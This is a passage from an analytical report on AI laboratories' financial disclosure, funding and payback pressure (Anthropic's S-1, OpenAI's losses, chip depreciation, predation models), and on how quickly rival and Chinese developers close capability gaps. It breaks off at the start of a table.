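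A confidential channel works better. Suppose laboratories can also warn defenders without the rival finding out, and that a private warning is worth 2.0 because it reaches fewer defenders. As long as some warnings remain public, advanced laboratories warn 20% of the time, and about half of those warnings are private. Other laboratories warn 22% of the time, always in public, and the rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings.

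It is harder to establish how strongly real developers react to each other. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is a clear case of a rumour changing what a laboratory works on, but public records don't show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

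The model applies to funding only by analogy. The analogy holds to the extent that a developer with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up, whether the rival is reacting to a safety warning or to a large chip order. But a safety warning also gives the rival a reason for caution, which a funding figure does not, so the rival might speed up more in response to news about money. A developer also gives up less by keeping its accounts from the public, since it can still show them to investors in confidence. The 8% and 18% figures therefore don't indicate how often developers would reveal their funding.

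### When a company gains by revealing

In some models of competition, companies choose to disclose information rather than withhold it. Baik and Kim (2025) modeled two companies that decide, before investing in research, whether to commit to revealing how much they invest. According to Ding, both companies commit to revealing it, whether they compete by setting quantities or prices.

A company might want its rival to know about its research investment, as a simple example shows. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total output of two companies, and each company spends 40 to make a unit. Each produces 20 units and earns 400. Company A then invests in research that lowers its unit cost to 31. If company B sees the investment, it expects A to produce more and cuts its own output to 17, while A produces 26 and earns 676. If B doesn't know about the investment and keeps producing 20, A produces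 24.5 and earns about 600. The research therefore adds 276 to A's earnings if B sees it but only about 200 if B doesn't, so if the research cost 230, A would invest only if B could see it. Ishinagi and Oh (2019) note in *Disclosure of Investment Information in Multiple Markets* that companies competing on quantity do invest more aggressively under disclosure.

Disclosure is harder to sustain when companies compete on price, because a rival that sees a company's costs fall may cut its own prices. Companies may still disclose their costs if those costs depend on how much they choose to invest, according to HKU Business School's *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*.

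AI developers are probably not in the position of company A. In Baik and Kim's model, a company makes its commitment before it invests, so it cannot wait to see whether the figure is flattering. AI developers usually announce a deal once they have it. The example also depends on the rival cutting back, whereas the largest AI developers have mostly answered each other's announcements with bigger ones. Rapidly growing demand could also explain the bigger announcements, but deterrence is still hard to see in the record.

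Revealing progress may also discourage a rival from continuing at all, and Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when this happens. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) add that a milestone can both prove that a project is feasible and show that the leader is further ahead. Ding reports that in their model, companies reveal the milestone when the second effect is stronger. Ding's own result reverses in a similar way if a laboratory's lead is too large for anyone to catch up.

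*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) presents an earlier version of the argument, in which the effect of disclosure depends on the rival's progress. Two companies each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and neither can see how far the other has got. Revealing a first breakthrough discourages a rival that has not made one, but a rival that has made one works harder because it now knows the two are level. Companies therefore reveal immediately only if the research is so difficult that the rival has probably made no progress. If the research is easy, they never reveal, and if it is moderately difficult, each would rather the other revealed first.

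Kocourek assumes that a company can prove its success without revealing how it achieved it, and gives SpaceX's rocket launches as an example. An AI model's score on a difficult test can serve the same purpose. But the leading AI laboratories are closely matched, and in Kocourek's model revealing a success tends to backfire when competitors are close. The model also implies that once one company has revealed a breakthrough, the other never reveals its own. Anthropic published its loss curve soon after OpenAI did, which seems to contradict this, but loss curves aren't quite breakthroughs, and Anthropic presented its measurements as a contribution to pacing AI development, which is not a motive in patent races.

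*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning can also discourage companies from disclosing breakthroughs along the way. Leaders of AI laboratories expect larger rewards than almost any earlier race offered.

The best evidence on how companies react to rivals' disclosures comes from drug research. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) followed individual clinical trials and found that companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival disclosed an early trial there, but more after a weak rival did. A study of 9,041 projects at 15 large drug companies, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, also found that a rival's progress both deters companies, because it signals tougher competition, and attracts them, because it suggests the treatment may work.

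If AI resembles drug research, a clear leader might gain by revealing its strength, while a weaker developer that revealed its position would only attract competition. But a drug patent lets the winner exclude others for years, and AI developers have much weaker protection. Proof that something is possible is therefore probably worth more to an AI developer's rivals than to a drug company's, and the Navier–Stokes episode seems to be an example.

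### Secrecy between states

Governments also compete, sometimes over weapons, and for them disclosure can be dangerous as well as expensive. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that a state that has agreed to limit its weapons has to let the other side check, but inspectors who see enough to confirm that it is complying may also see where it is weak. An agreement is possible only if inspections can expose cheating without making the state unsafe, and often they can't.

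Iraq's experience shows that the fear can be reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

A budget reveals much less than an inspection. A rival can use it to estimate a data centre's scale, but not to learn where the site is, how well guarded it is or what software it runs. At the $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's estimates imply, a capital budget of $3.8 billion would suggest a site of roughly 100 megawatts, though a rival could also estimate the scale from satellite images.

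American officials have fought to keep intelligence budgets secret. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, published the total budgets for 1997 ($26.6 billion) and 1998 ($26.7 billion) but refused to publish the next one. He argued in court that a series of totals would help foreign intelligence services spot changes and connect them with particular programmes. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the government to disclose the total. The government has done so every year since, and any resulting harm was either small or has not been made public.

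Budgets are much worse at proving restraint. Totals depend heavily on how a government defines AI, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could fund it from its energy or health budget. Publishing totals is therefore fairly safe but would reassure very few people. Coe and Vaynman's argument gives governments only a weak reason to withhold an AI total but a stronger reason to withhold the breakdown, because a rival could see which military projects were short of money.

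Governments may also be unsure which impression they want to give. Disclosing a small AI budget could calm a rival that fears a race but encourage one that is looking for weakness. Like a company unsure of its audience, a government in this position might prefer to publish nothing.

### The motive to exaggerate

Some organisations are willing to publish a figure only if it is large. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, attributes part of the hype about AI to the way investors fund it. Funding is plentiful, but investors expect quick results and returns, so researchers have a reason to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is. Thais gives the example of self-driving cars, which Elon Musk called almost a solved problem in 2015. Two years later, Jensen Huang said the industry could realise the vision "right now", but in 2024 driverless taxis still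 operated in only a few cities.

Exaggeration is riskier when someone else controls the evidence. Thais also mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to improve its marketing. The organisers caught Baidu because they ran the server that marked the entries, but nobody marks predictions about AGI in this way.

Public attention also affects how tempted managers are to inflate earnings. Research described by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) found that managers of obscure companies have little reason to do so, because few investors are watching. The temptation grows as a company becomes better known, up to about 17 media articles a year and just over six analysts. Beyond that, managers become less likely to overstate performance because the consequences of misstating it are more serious.

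Frontier developers can be the subject of 17 articles in a morning. The research suggests that this attention should make them careful, but it studied reported earnings, which auditors and analysts can examine. A private developer's revenue is harder to check, as the confusion over OpenAI's $70 billion run rate showed.

Exaggeration also leads companies and states to withhold information later. A minister who has announced £14 billion of private investment gains nothing by listing the sites where construction has not started. A company that has announced "up to $100 billion" has little reason to disclose that the contract is unsigned. An inflated announcement may even discourage competitors in the way Kocourek describes, if they believe it.

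### Which explanation fits which gap

Much of this silence can be explained without assuming a deliberate strategy. A private company below the legal thresholds has no duty to publish accounts, and publishing them would bring extra work and possible lawsuits for little benefit. Researchers have no agreed scientific definition of AGI, as Thais points out, so a developer could give an honest date for reaching it and its audience still wouldn't know what to expect. A government that has never defined AI spending cannot publish the total, even if it wants to.

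How organisations respond to a new disclosure requirement can help separate these mundane causes from strategic ones. An organisation that was silent only because nobody required disclosure should then publish without much resistance, while one that fears its rivals will publish as little as the rules allow.

| What outsiders cannot see | Likeliest explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
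| Private developers' accounts | No legal duty | Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax published theirs in order to list |
| Anthropic's payments to each cloud partner | Proprietary cost | The company left them out even when it had to publish its accounts |
| Detailed evidence on how AI speeds up research | Fear of rivals' reactions | Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers |
| What an AGI date means | No agreed definition | Hassabis and Legg use the term differently |
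| Progress on announced investments | Exaggeration | The Guardian found a scaffolding yard on a supercomputer site |
| Total government spending on AI | No agreed definition | Two counts of the Pentagon's 2021 request differ sixfold |
| The breakdown of intelligence budgets | Security | The US government publishes only the total |

The accounts are the clearest case of information withheld because no duty required its publication. If publishing them had been ruinous, Anthropic could have stayed private and kept raising money from private investors. By listing, it showed that it valued access to the public markets more than the secrecy of its accounts. The harm it expected from publishing them may still have been large, and the decision to list isn't evidence of how harmful it would be to publish the contracts that Anthropic had not filed by early November.

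The redactions in METR's report are the best evidence that developers fear their rivals' reactions, because Anthropic itself gave that reason and METR, an outsider, saw what it removed. A company can also claim commercial sensitivity to hide something embarrassing. METR's right to comment on the redactions makes that less likely here, but most redactions are made without an outsider who can see what was removed and comment on it.

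It is harder to tell why companies withhold training schedules. They may fear that a competitor who knew the date of a training run could hurry its own release. They may also want to avoid headlines about delays if the schedule slips. SpaceX's mention of Grok 5 in its S-1 suggests that at least one developer thought it could reveal part of its plans without much harm, or that its lawyers insisted on the disclosure.

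Accounting rules don't require Alphabet to report Google DeepMind's costs separately, though it could choose to. That it hasn't suggests that it doesn't want to help OpenAI and Anthropic compare budgets, or that its shareholders haven't pressed for the figure. The Gulf funds have a similar reason to stay silent, since revealing what they paid for one developer would weaken their position in negotiations with the next.

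Almost any of these reasons could explain why DeepSeek's accounts aren't public. The company has no duty to publish them, disclosure might help its competitors as it might any developer's, and the state may prefer not to advertise its subsidies. American export controls add a motive that Western developers don't have, because a Chinese company that published a full inventory of its chips could expose suppliers who had broken the rules. Unless a stock market listing or a new law forces DeepSeek to disclose more, outsiders have no good way to tell which reason matters most.

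## Whether a funding lead can earn back its cost

Anthropic's S-1 and the leaks about OpenAI contain enough figures to test a common argument about money in AI, which is that a developer with far more funding than its rivals would struggle to keep the advantage. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The leader spends its extra money on models and chips, which lose value fast.
2. The people who supplied the money want it back, with a profit, within a set time.
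3. The leader therefore has to earn the money quickly, raise more or cut its spending.
4. If it can neither earn nor raise enough, it cuts back and the lead shrinks.

Payback pressure is the demand to earn back money that a developer has spent or owes. It is short-term if the deadline is within about two years and medium-term if it is about two to six years away. The argument's steps follow from one another, so its conclusion depends mostly on how quickly models earn money and how long funders will wait.

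### What GPT-5 cost and earned

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own research, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs more. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested this for Epoch AI using press reports about OpenAI. Revenue from a single model isn't public, so they counted all of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

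OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming smooth growth, the researchers estimated that revenue averaged roughly $1.5 billion a month over GPT-5's four months, or $6 billion in all. They also estimated that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion that year on computing to serve users. Those four months brought in nearly half of the year's revenue, so the researchers assigned them nearly half of the cost, about $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of $2 billion.

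OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn that back, but it replaced GPT-5 after four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 before then.

The researchers give a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45% for the gross margin, which would put payback between seven and thirteen months. Gross profit also overstates the return, because salaries, marketing and office costs used up nearly all of the $2 billion, and OpenAI reportedly had to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue.

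The $5 billion figure is harder to defend. Sevilla and colleagues call the calculation illustrative because research can't be cleanly divided between models. Earlier models such as o1 probably helped with GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help with its successors.

That second point is a common reply to the whole argument, and accounting for it shortens the payback period when research budgets are growing. Suppose half of the research for each model remains useful for the next, and the model before GPT-5 cost $2 billion. GPT-5's share of the cost would then be half of its own $5 billion plus half of the earlier $2 billion, or $3.5 billion. Payback would take seven months instead of ten, which is still longer than GPT-5 lasted.

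Gross profit still falls short of research cost over a longer period. When Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2, gross profit came to about $4 billion by early March 2026, but research cost came to over $7 billion. They thought three more months might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month, it would take more than four.

They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since even an unprofitable model attracts customers and helps a laboratory raise money for the next one. Raising more money is the option described in the third step of the argument, and a leader is usually best placed to use it.

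### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's finances in late 2025 looked much like OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion.

The following six months were very different. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and cash from operations of $3.93 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic rented most of its compute, so its capital expenditure was only $482 million, leaving about $3.45 billion of that cash.

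Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. That cost includes research as well as serving customers, so a ratio above 1 means that revenue covers both, though not necessarily salaries.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | | | just under 0.7 |
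| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

*Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a total cost of $8.945 billion for the half-year. Subtracting the second quarter's $5.6 billion leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

Sevilla and colleagues' estimates allow a similar calculation for OpenAI. In 2025 it earned $13.1 billion and spent about $17.1 billion on computing for users and research, a ratio of 0.77. Anthropic's ratio was slightly lower at the end of 2025 and far higher six months later. Some of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. But Anthropic's own ratio tripled in two quarters, so the GPT-5 calculation seems to apply to an early stage of the business, which a developer can leave quickly.

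Anthropic's models lose value fast, but they earned a great deal in their first six months. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old.

The third quarter was weaker. About half of the compute bill was for short-term rentals, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without the charge for matching employees' donations, the quarter's $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion.

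The money Anthropic has already spent is a far smaller problem than the money it has promised to spend. Its cash in October was only about $10 billion less than the total it had raised, and at the pace of the first half of 2026 it would earn back the difference in about a year and a half.

### Ten-year contracts and customers who can leave

The contracts Tully added up total $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. The later total of $900.9 billion covers more agreements, and the 70% figure may not apply to it.

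According to Sean, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon. It can leave the Amazon contract, which runs to 2036, only if Amazon seriously breaches the terms and fails to fix the problem. Microsoft's contract is a little looser because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 2% of the $441 billion. Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

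In September, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. That growth may not last, because customers can raise or lower their spending without signing anything.

Anthropic has some time before most of the payments are due. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The rest of the $451.6 billion expected by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year.

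Anthropic roughly broke even in the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute. If that ratio holds, it will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support those payments, which is three times its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise says that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. To reach $200 billion by the middle of 2029, Anthropic would have to grow by a little under 50% a year, and it grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

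Suppose instead that revenue levels off at $68 billion a year, that Anthropic buys no compute beyond these contracts, and that its other costs stay at about $22 billion a year. It would lose about $25 billion in the first year and $70 billion in each later year. Its $147 billion of cash, investments and available credit would run out around the middle of 2029. The November share offering, which Tully expected to raise about $100 billion, would make the money last until late 2030.

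Anthropic therefore faces pressure to earn back its costs in the medium term. Even if growth stopped, it would have more than two years before it ran out of money, though funders would react long before then. This estimate leaves out Anthropic's right to cancel the SpaceX agreements at 90 days' notice, which would give it more time, and any new contracts, which would probably give it less.

Amodei says the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If its forecasts are well calibrated, there is about a one in ten chance of slower growth. It could have bought less compute, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers were already hitting usage limits and outages in April. A developer that buys too little compute loses customers to rivals.

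### OpenAI's losses and the case for growth

OpenAI is under more pressure. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports, from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, that its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Including it gives a loss of about $13.5 billion, which is the fairer number to compare with Anthropic's $567 million.

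OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $3.3 billion while adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio continued, the loss per dollar would keep falling towards 24 cents but never reach zero.

A growing company may have good reasons to accept this. Suppose a developer earns $2 for every $1 it spends on computing to serve customers. If it spends $5 billion on serving customers and $5 billion on research, it breaks even. If it expects three times as many customers next year and wants this year's research budget to match next year's serving budget, it spends $15 billion on research and loses $10 billion, even though every customer is profitable. Once growth stops, it can return to $5 billion of research and break even again, provided its customers stay.

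Investors have accepted such losses before. Sevilla and colleagues mention Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's adjusted losses exceeded $20 billion in two quarters, so its investors need more capital than Uber's did.

Anthropic's recent history is a better argument for waiting. Its projected loss for 2025 was about $1.16 per dollar of revenue, slightly worse than OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, but the company made an operating profit within two quarters. The two loss figures exclude different costs, and one company's quick turnaround doesn't make another's likely. Still, an investor who refused to fund Anthropic because of its 2025 losses would have made an expensive mistake.

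The growth argument is weaker on whether a lead lasts, because a developer that cuts research to become profitable gives up what kept it ahead. Long compute contracts also make cutting back harder, since the developer still has to pay. It can use its research chips to serve customers instead, but that helps only if there are more customers to serve.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Whoever owns the chips has to earn back their cost before they lose their value, and the industry disagrees about how long chips keep their value. Their expected lifespan affects reported profits through depreciation, the part of the price that the owner records as a cost each year. If a company pays $36 billion for chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $6 billion a year. If they last only three, the cost rises to $12 billion a year, and a business that seemed profitable may not be.

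In early 2025 Meta lengthened the expected life of some of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That November the investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, said that Nvidia's products had a cycle of only two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciated their chips over four to six years because the chips lasted that long, and that chips it had launched in 2020 were still in heavy use.

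Both sides have a point, because Burry was talking about how often better chips come out and Nvidia about how long people keep using old ones. A five-year-old chip may be a poor choice for training a frontier model but still work well for running a smaller model that answers simple questions. Its earnings depend on how scarce computing power is. Anthropic's bill for short-term rentals suggests that computing power was very scarce in the summer of 2026, which supports the longer estimates of chip life for now. If the data centres under construction end the shortage, rents on old chips could fall quickly.

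A developer that rents chips leaves much of this risk with their owner, though it may be locked into a contract at an earlier, higher price. Anthropic is starting to take on more of the risk. Tully reports that the company will buy the chips for some of its data centres, and that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

### Shareholders and lenders

Shareholders and lenders put different kinds of pressure on a developer to earn back its spending. A shareholder normally cannot demand the money back. Shareholders who want to leave sell their shares to someone else, and the company pays nothing. Anthropic's early investors could make a large profit this way even if the company never earned back its spending, and the people who bought their shares would then bear the loss. Shareholders' impatience affects a developer mainly when it tries to sell new shares.

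The second step of the argument, that funders want their money back within a set time, is literally true only of debt. A lender sets a date for repayment, and if the developer misses a payment, the lender can take whatever the developer pledged as security or force it into bankruptcy.

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that debt was not financing the AI boom, so a crash would mostly hurt shareholders. The Bank of England was more concerned that December, citing industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt. The Federal Reserve counted nearly $1 trillion of exposure at the largest American banking groups, which makes Gourinchas's reassurance look out of date.

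Central banks are concerned about losses at banks and insurers, and a developer could lose its lead without causing any. Their warnings still matter because they show that more of the funding is now debt that must be repaid by a set date. Cloud companies and data-centre builders do much of the borrowing, so a developer might first notice the pressure to repay when a landlord asks for a deposit or can't finish a building.

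Developers can postpone the pressure for a while. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's construction plans and concluded in August 2026 that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Some loans, such as Broadcom's to Anthropic, also defer payments.

### Rivals who exploit a deadline

Funders' deadlines can also give rivals a reason to attack. The economists Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained how in their 1990 paper *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*. If a funder can't verify what a company earns, its only reliable way to get paid is to refuse the next round of money unless the company pays.

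Suppose a company needs $10 million in each of two years. Each year it earns either $80 million or nothing, with equal chances, and only the company knows which. In the second year it will always claim to have earned nothing, because the funder has no further round to withhold. So the funder offers a second round only if the company pays $30 million after the first year. A company that earned $80 million agrees, since another year is worth $40 million to it on average. Half the time the funder receives $30 million and reinvests $10 million, so on average it just recovers its first $10 million.

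The company might also have a rival with plenty of cash that would earn an extra $20 million in the second year if the company were gone. The rival can raise the chance of a bad first year for the company from 50% to 75% by cutting its prices. That makes the company's exit 25 percentage points more likely, which is worth $5 million to the rival, so it will cut prices if doing so costs less than that. A funder that expects these price cuts will not invest, because it would recover only half of its money.

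The funder can deter the rival by also giving a second round to one failed company in five. The rival's expected gain then falls to $4 million, so price cuts that cost $4.5 million are no longer worthwhile. But the funder must now charge successful companies $32 million to cover the failures it supports. That is the most they will pay, because they have a one in five chance of getting a second round for nothing. If the funder supported a larger share of failed companies, it would lose money.

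Parts of this model fit AI developers. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the same quarter that Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts cost it $600 million. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to frighten Anthropic's funders, and a company losing over $10 billion a quarter is badly placed to try.

Google looks more like the rival in the model. It has a large income from advertising, sells competing AI models, and can tie $30 billion of its own funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. In principle, it could cut the price of Gemini until Anthropic missed the targets. But Google also owns part of Anthropic and expects at least $121.3 billion from it for computing, so it would be hurting one of its biggest customers.

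Anthropic's funders also know more than the funder in the model, because they can read audited accounts. They may still be unable to tell whether a bad quarter came from a poor AI model or from a rival's price cuts, and a rival can exploit that. A patient funder deters only the rivals who know it is patient, so keeping funding terms secret loses some of that protection.

### Laboratories inside profitable companies

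The argument fits OpenAI best. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI's adjusted losses exceed $40 billion a year, and outside funders have to cover most of the cash portion. The argument fits Anthropic less well for now, but the payments due after 2027 could change that if growth slows sharply.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, is funded by Google's advertising, so it doesn't depend on outside investors to approve another round each year. A rival that cut its prices might reduce Gemini's sales but would have little effect on Google's search income.

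Profitable companies can fund a money-losing division for a long time. Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual reality and smart glasses, lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025, and Meta kept funding it after Meta's share price collapsed in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so shareholders who disliked the spending could sell their shares but couldn't stop it. Meta eventually cut jobs in the division, but a venture-funded company with the same results would probably have closed years earlier.

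Frontier AI may be too expensive even for funders this patient. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI construction, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described as a threat to Anthropic's lead. Even one of the world's most profitable companies, then, wanted outside money. Google can raise it on much better terms than OpenAI can, because lenders can rely on Google's advertising income if its AI business disappoints.

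Rivals can use OpenAI's leaked losses to estimate when it will next need money. They can't do the same for DeepMind, because Alphabet doesn't publish DeepMind's costs and may limit its budget only informally, by what a few executives and directors will accept.

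## Whether a funding lead lasts against rivals and budget cuts

A developer can satisfy its investors and still lose its lead, because rivals may catch up for less than the leader spent to get ahead. A government can also lose its lead if it cuts an expensive AI programme to repair its finances after a recession, a war or a pandemic.

### Why followers pay less

A leader pays for the experiments that fail as well as those that work. Followers can skip many of the failures once they know what worked, whether they learn it from a published paper, from a researcher they hire away or from seeing that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several laboratories had their own reasoning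 models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 needed.

Rivals also save money by training an equivalent model later than the leader. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that trained its model six months after the leader would need about 40% less compute, and one that waited a year would need about 65% less. But the leader gets the same savings on its next model, so waiting alone doesn't let a rival catch up.

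Followers can also send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to reproduce the answers, a technique loosely known as distillation. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic alleges that four Chinese competitors had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

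A newcomer can skip most of the expensive early training by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 this way from Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest of these scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored only 28.9%.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Followers also learn from published papers and from people they hire from other laboratories, but leaders use the same sources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a several-fold reduction doesn't make up the difference. Even a follower that learned exactly how a model was made on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

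Leaders can also make copying harder. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), better defences against distillation have helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). On November 19 a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres took effect. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all access to those chips. Companies that are running late have a reason to blame US restrictions, and Z.ai did release a smaller upgrade in the same week. Still, the delays suggest that some of the catching up was cheap only because Chinese companies could use American models' outputs and American chips.

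tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. If the derived share is large, rivals would take longer to pass a leader that ran out of money than their present distance suggests.

### The lag in months

Testers measure a lag by scoring a follower's best model and finding when a leader first released one as good. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes tests that nobody outside the centre has seen. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* have both measured the lag in hacking skills.

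| Follower and leader | Skill | Tester | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models since January 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| Open and closed models, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Open and closed models, GLM-5.3 (tested October 2026) | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | General | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
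| Chinese and US models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | CAISI | about 8 |
| Chinese and US models, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | CAISI | about 6 |

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so several rows describe the same few developers. Much of the disagreement between the rows comes from differences in the tests used. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the leading American models on competition mathematics, where the questions are public. On an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, it scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap gives eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

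Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lags behind the leading models vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding. On Epoch AI's index, SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April, so by that measure Moonshot was less than three months behind. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall. Lambert, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), objects that any single number hides which skills lag.

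The gap has not closed steadily either. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking, previously six to ten months, had narrowed, whereas Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap between open and closed models widened slightly after October 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China only two to three months behind and argues that restricting its access to compute will not preserve America's lead. Its estimate of the lag is lower than any in the table, so it is a weak basis for that argument.

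### Spending and rank

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough test of whether higher spending leads to a higher rank. The estimates for the first three models here are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
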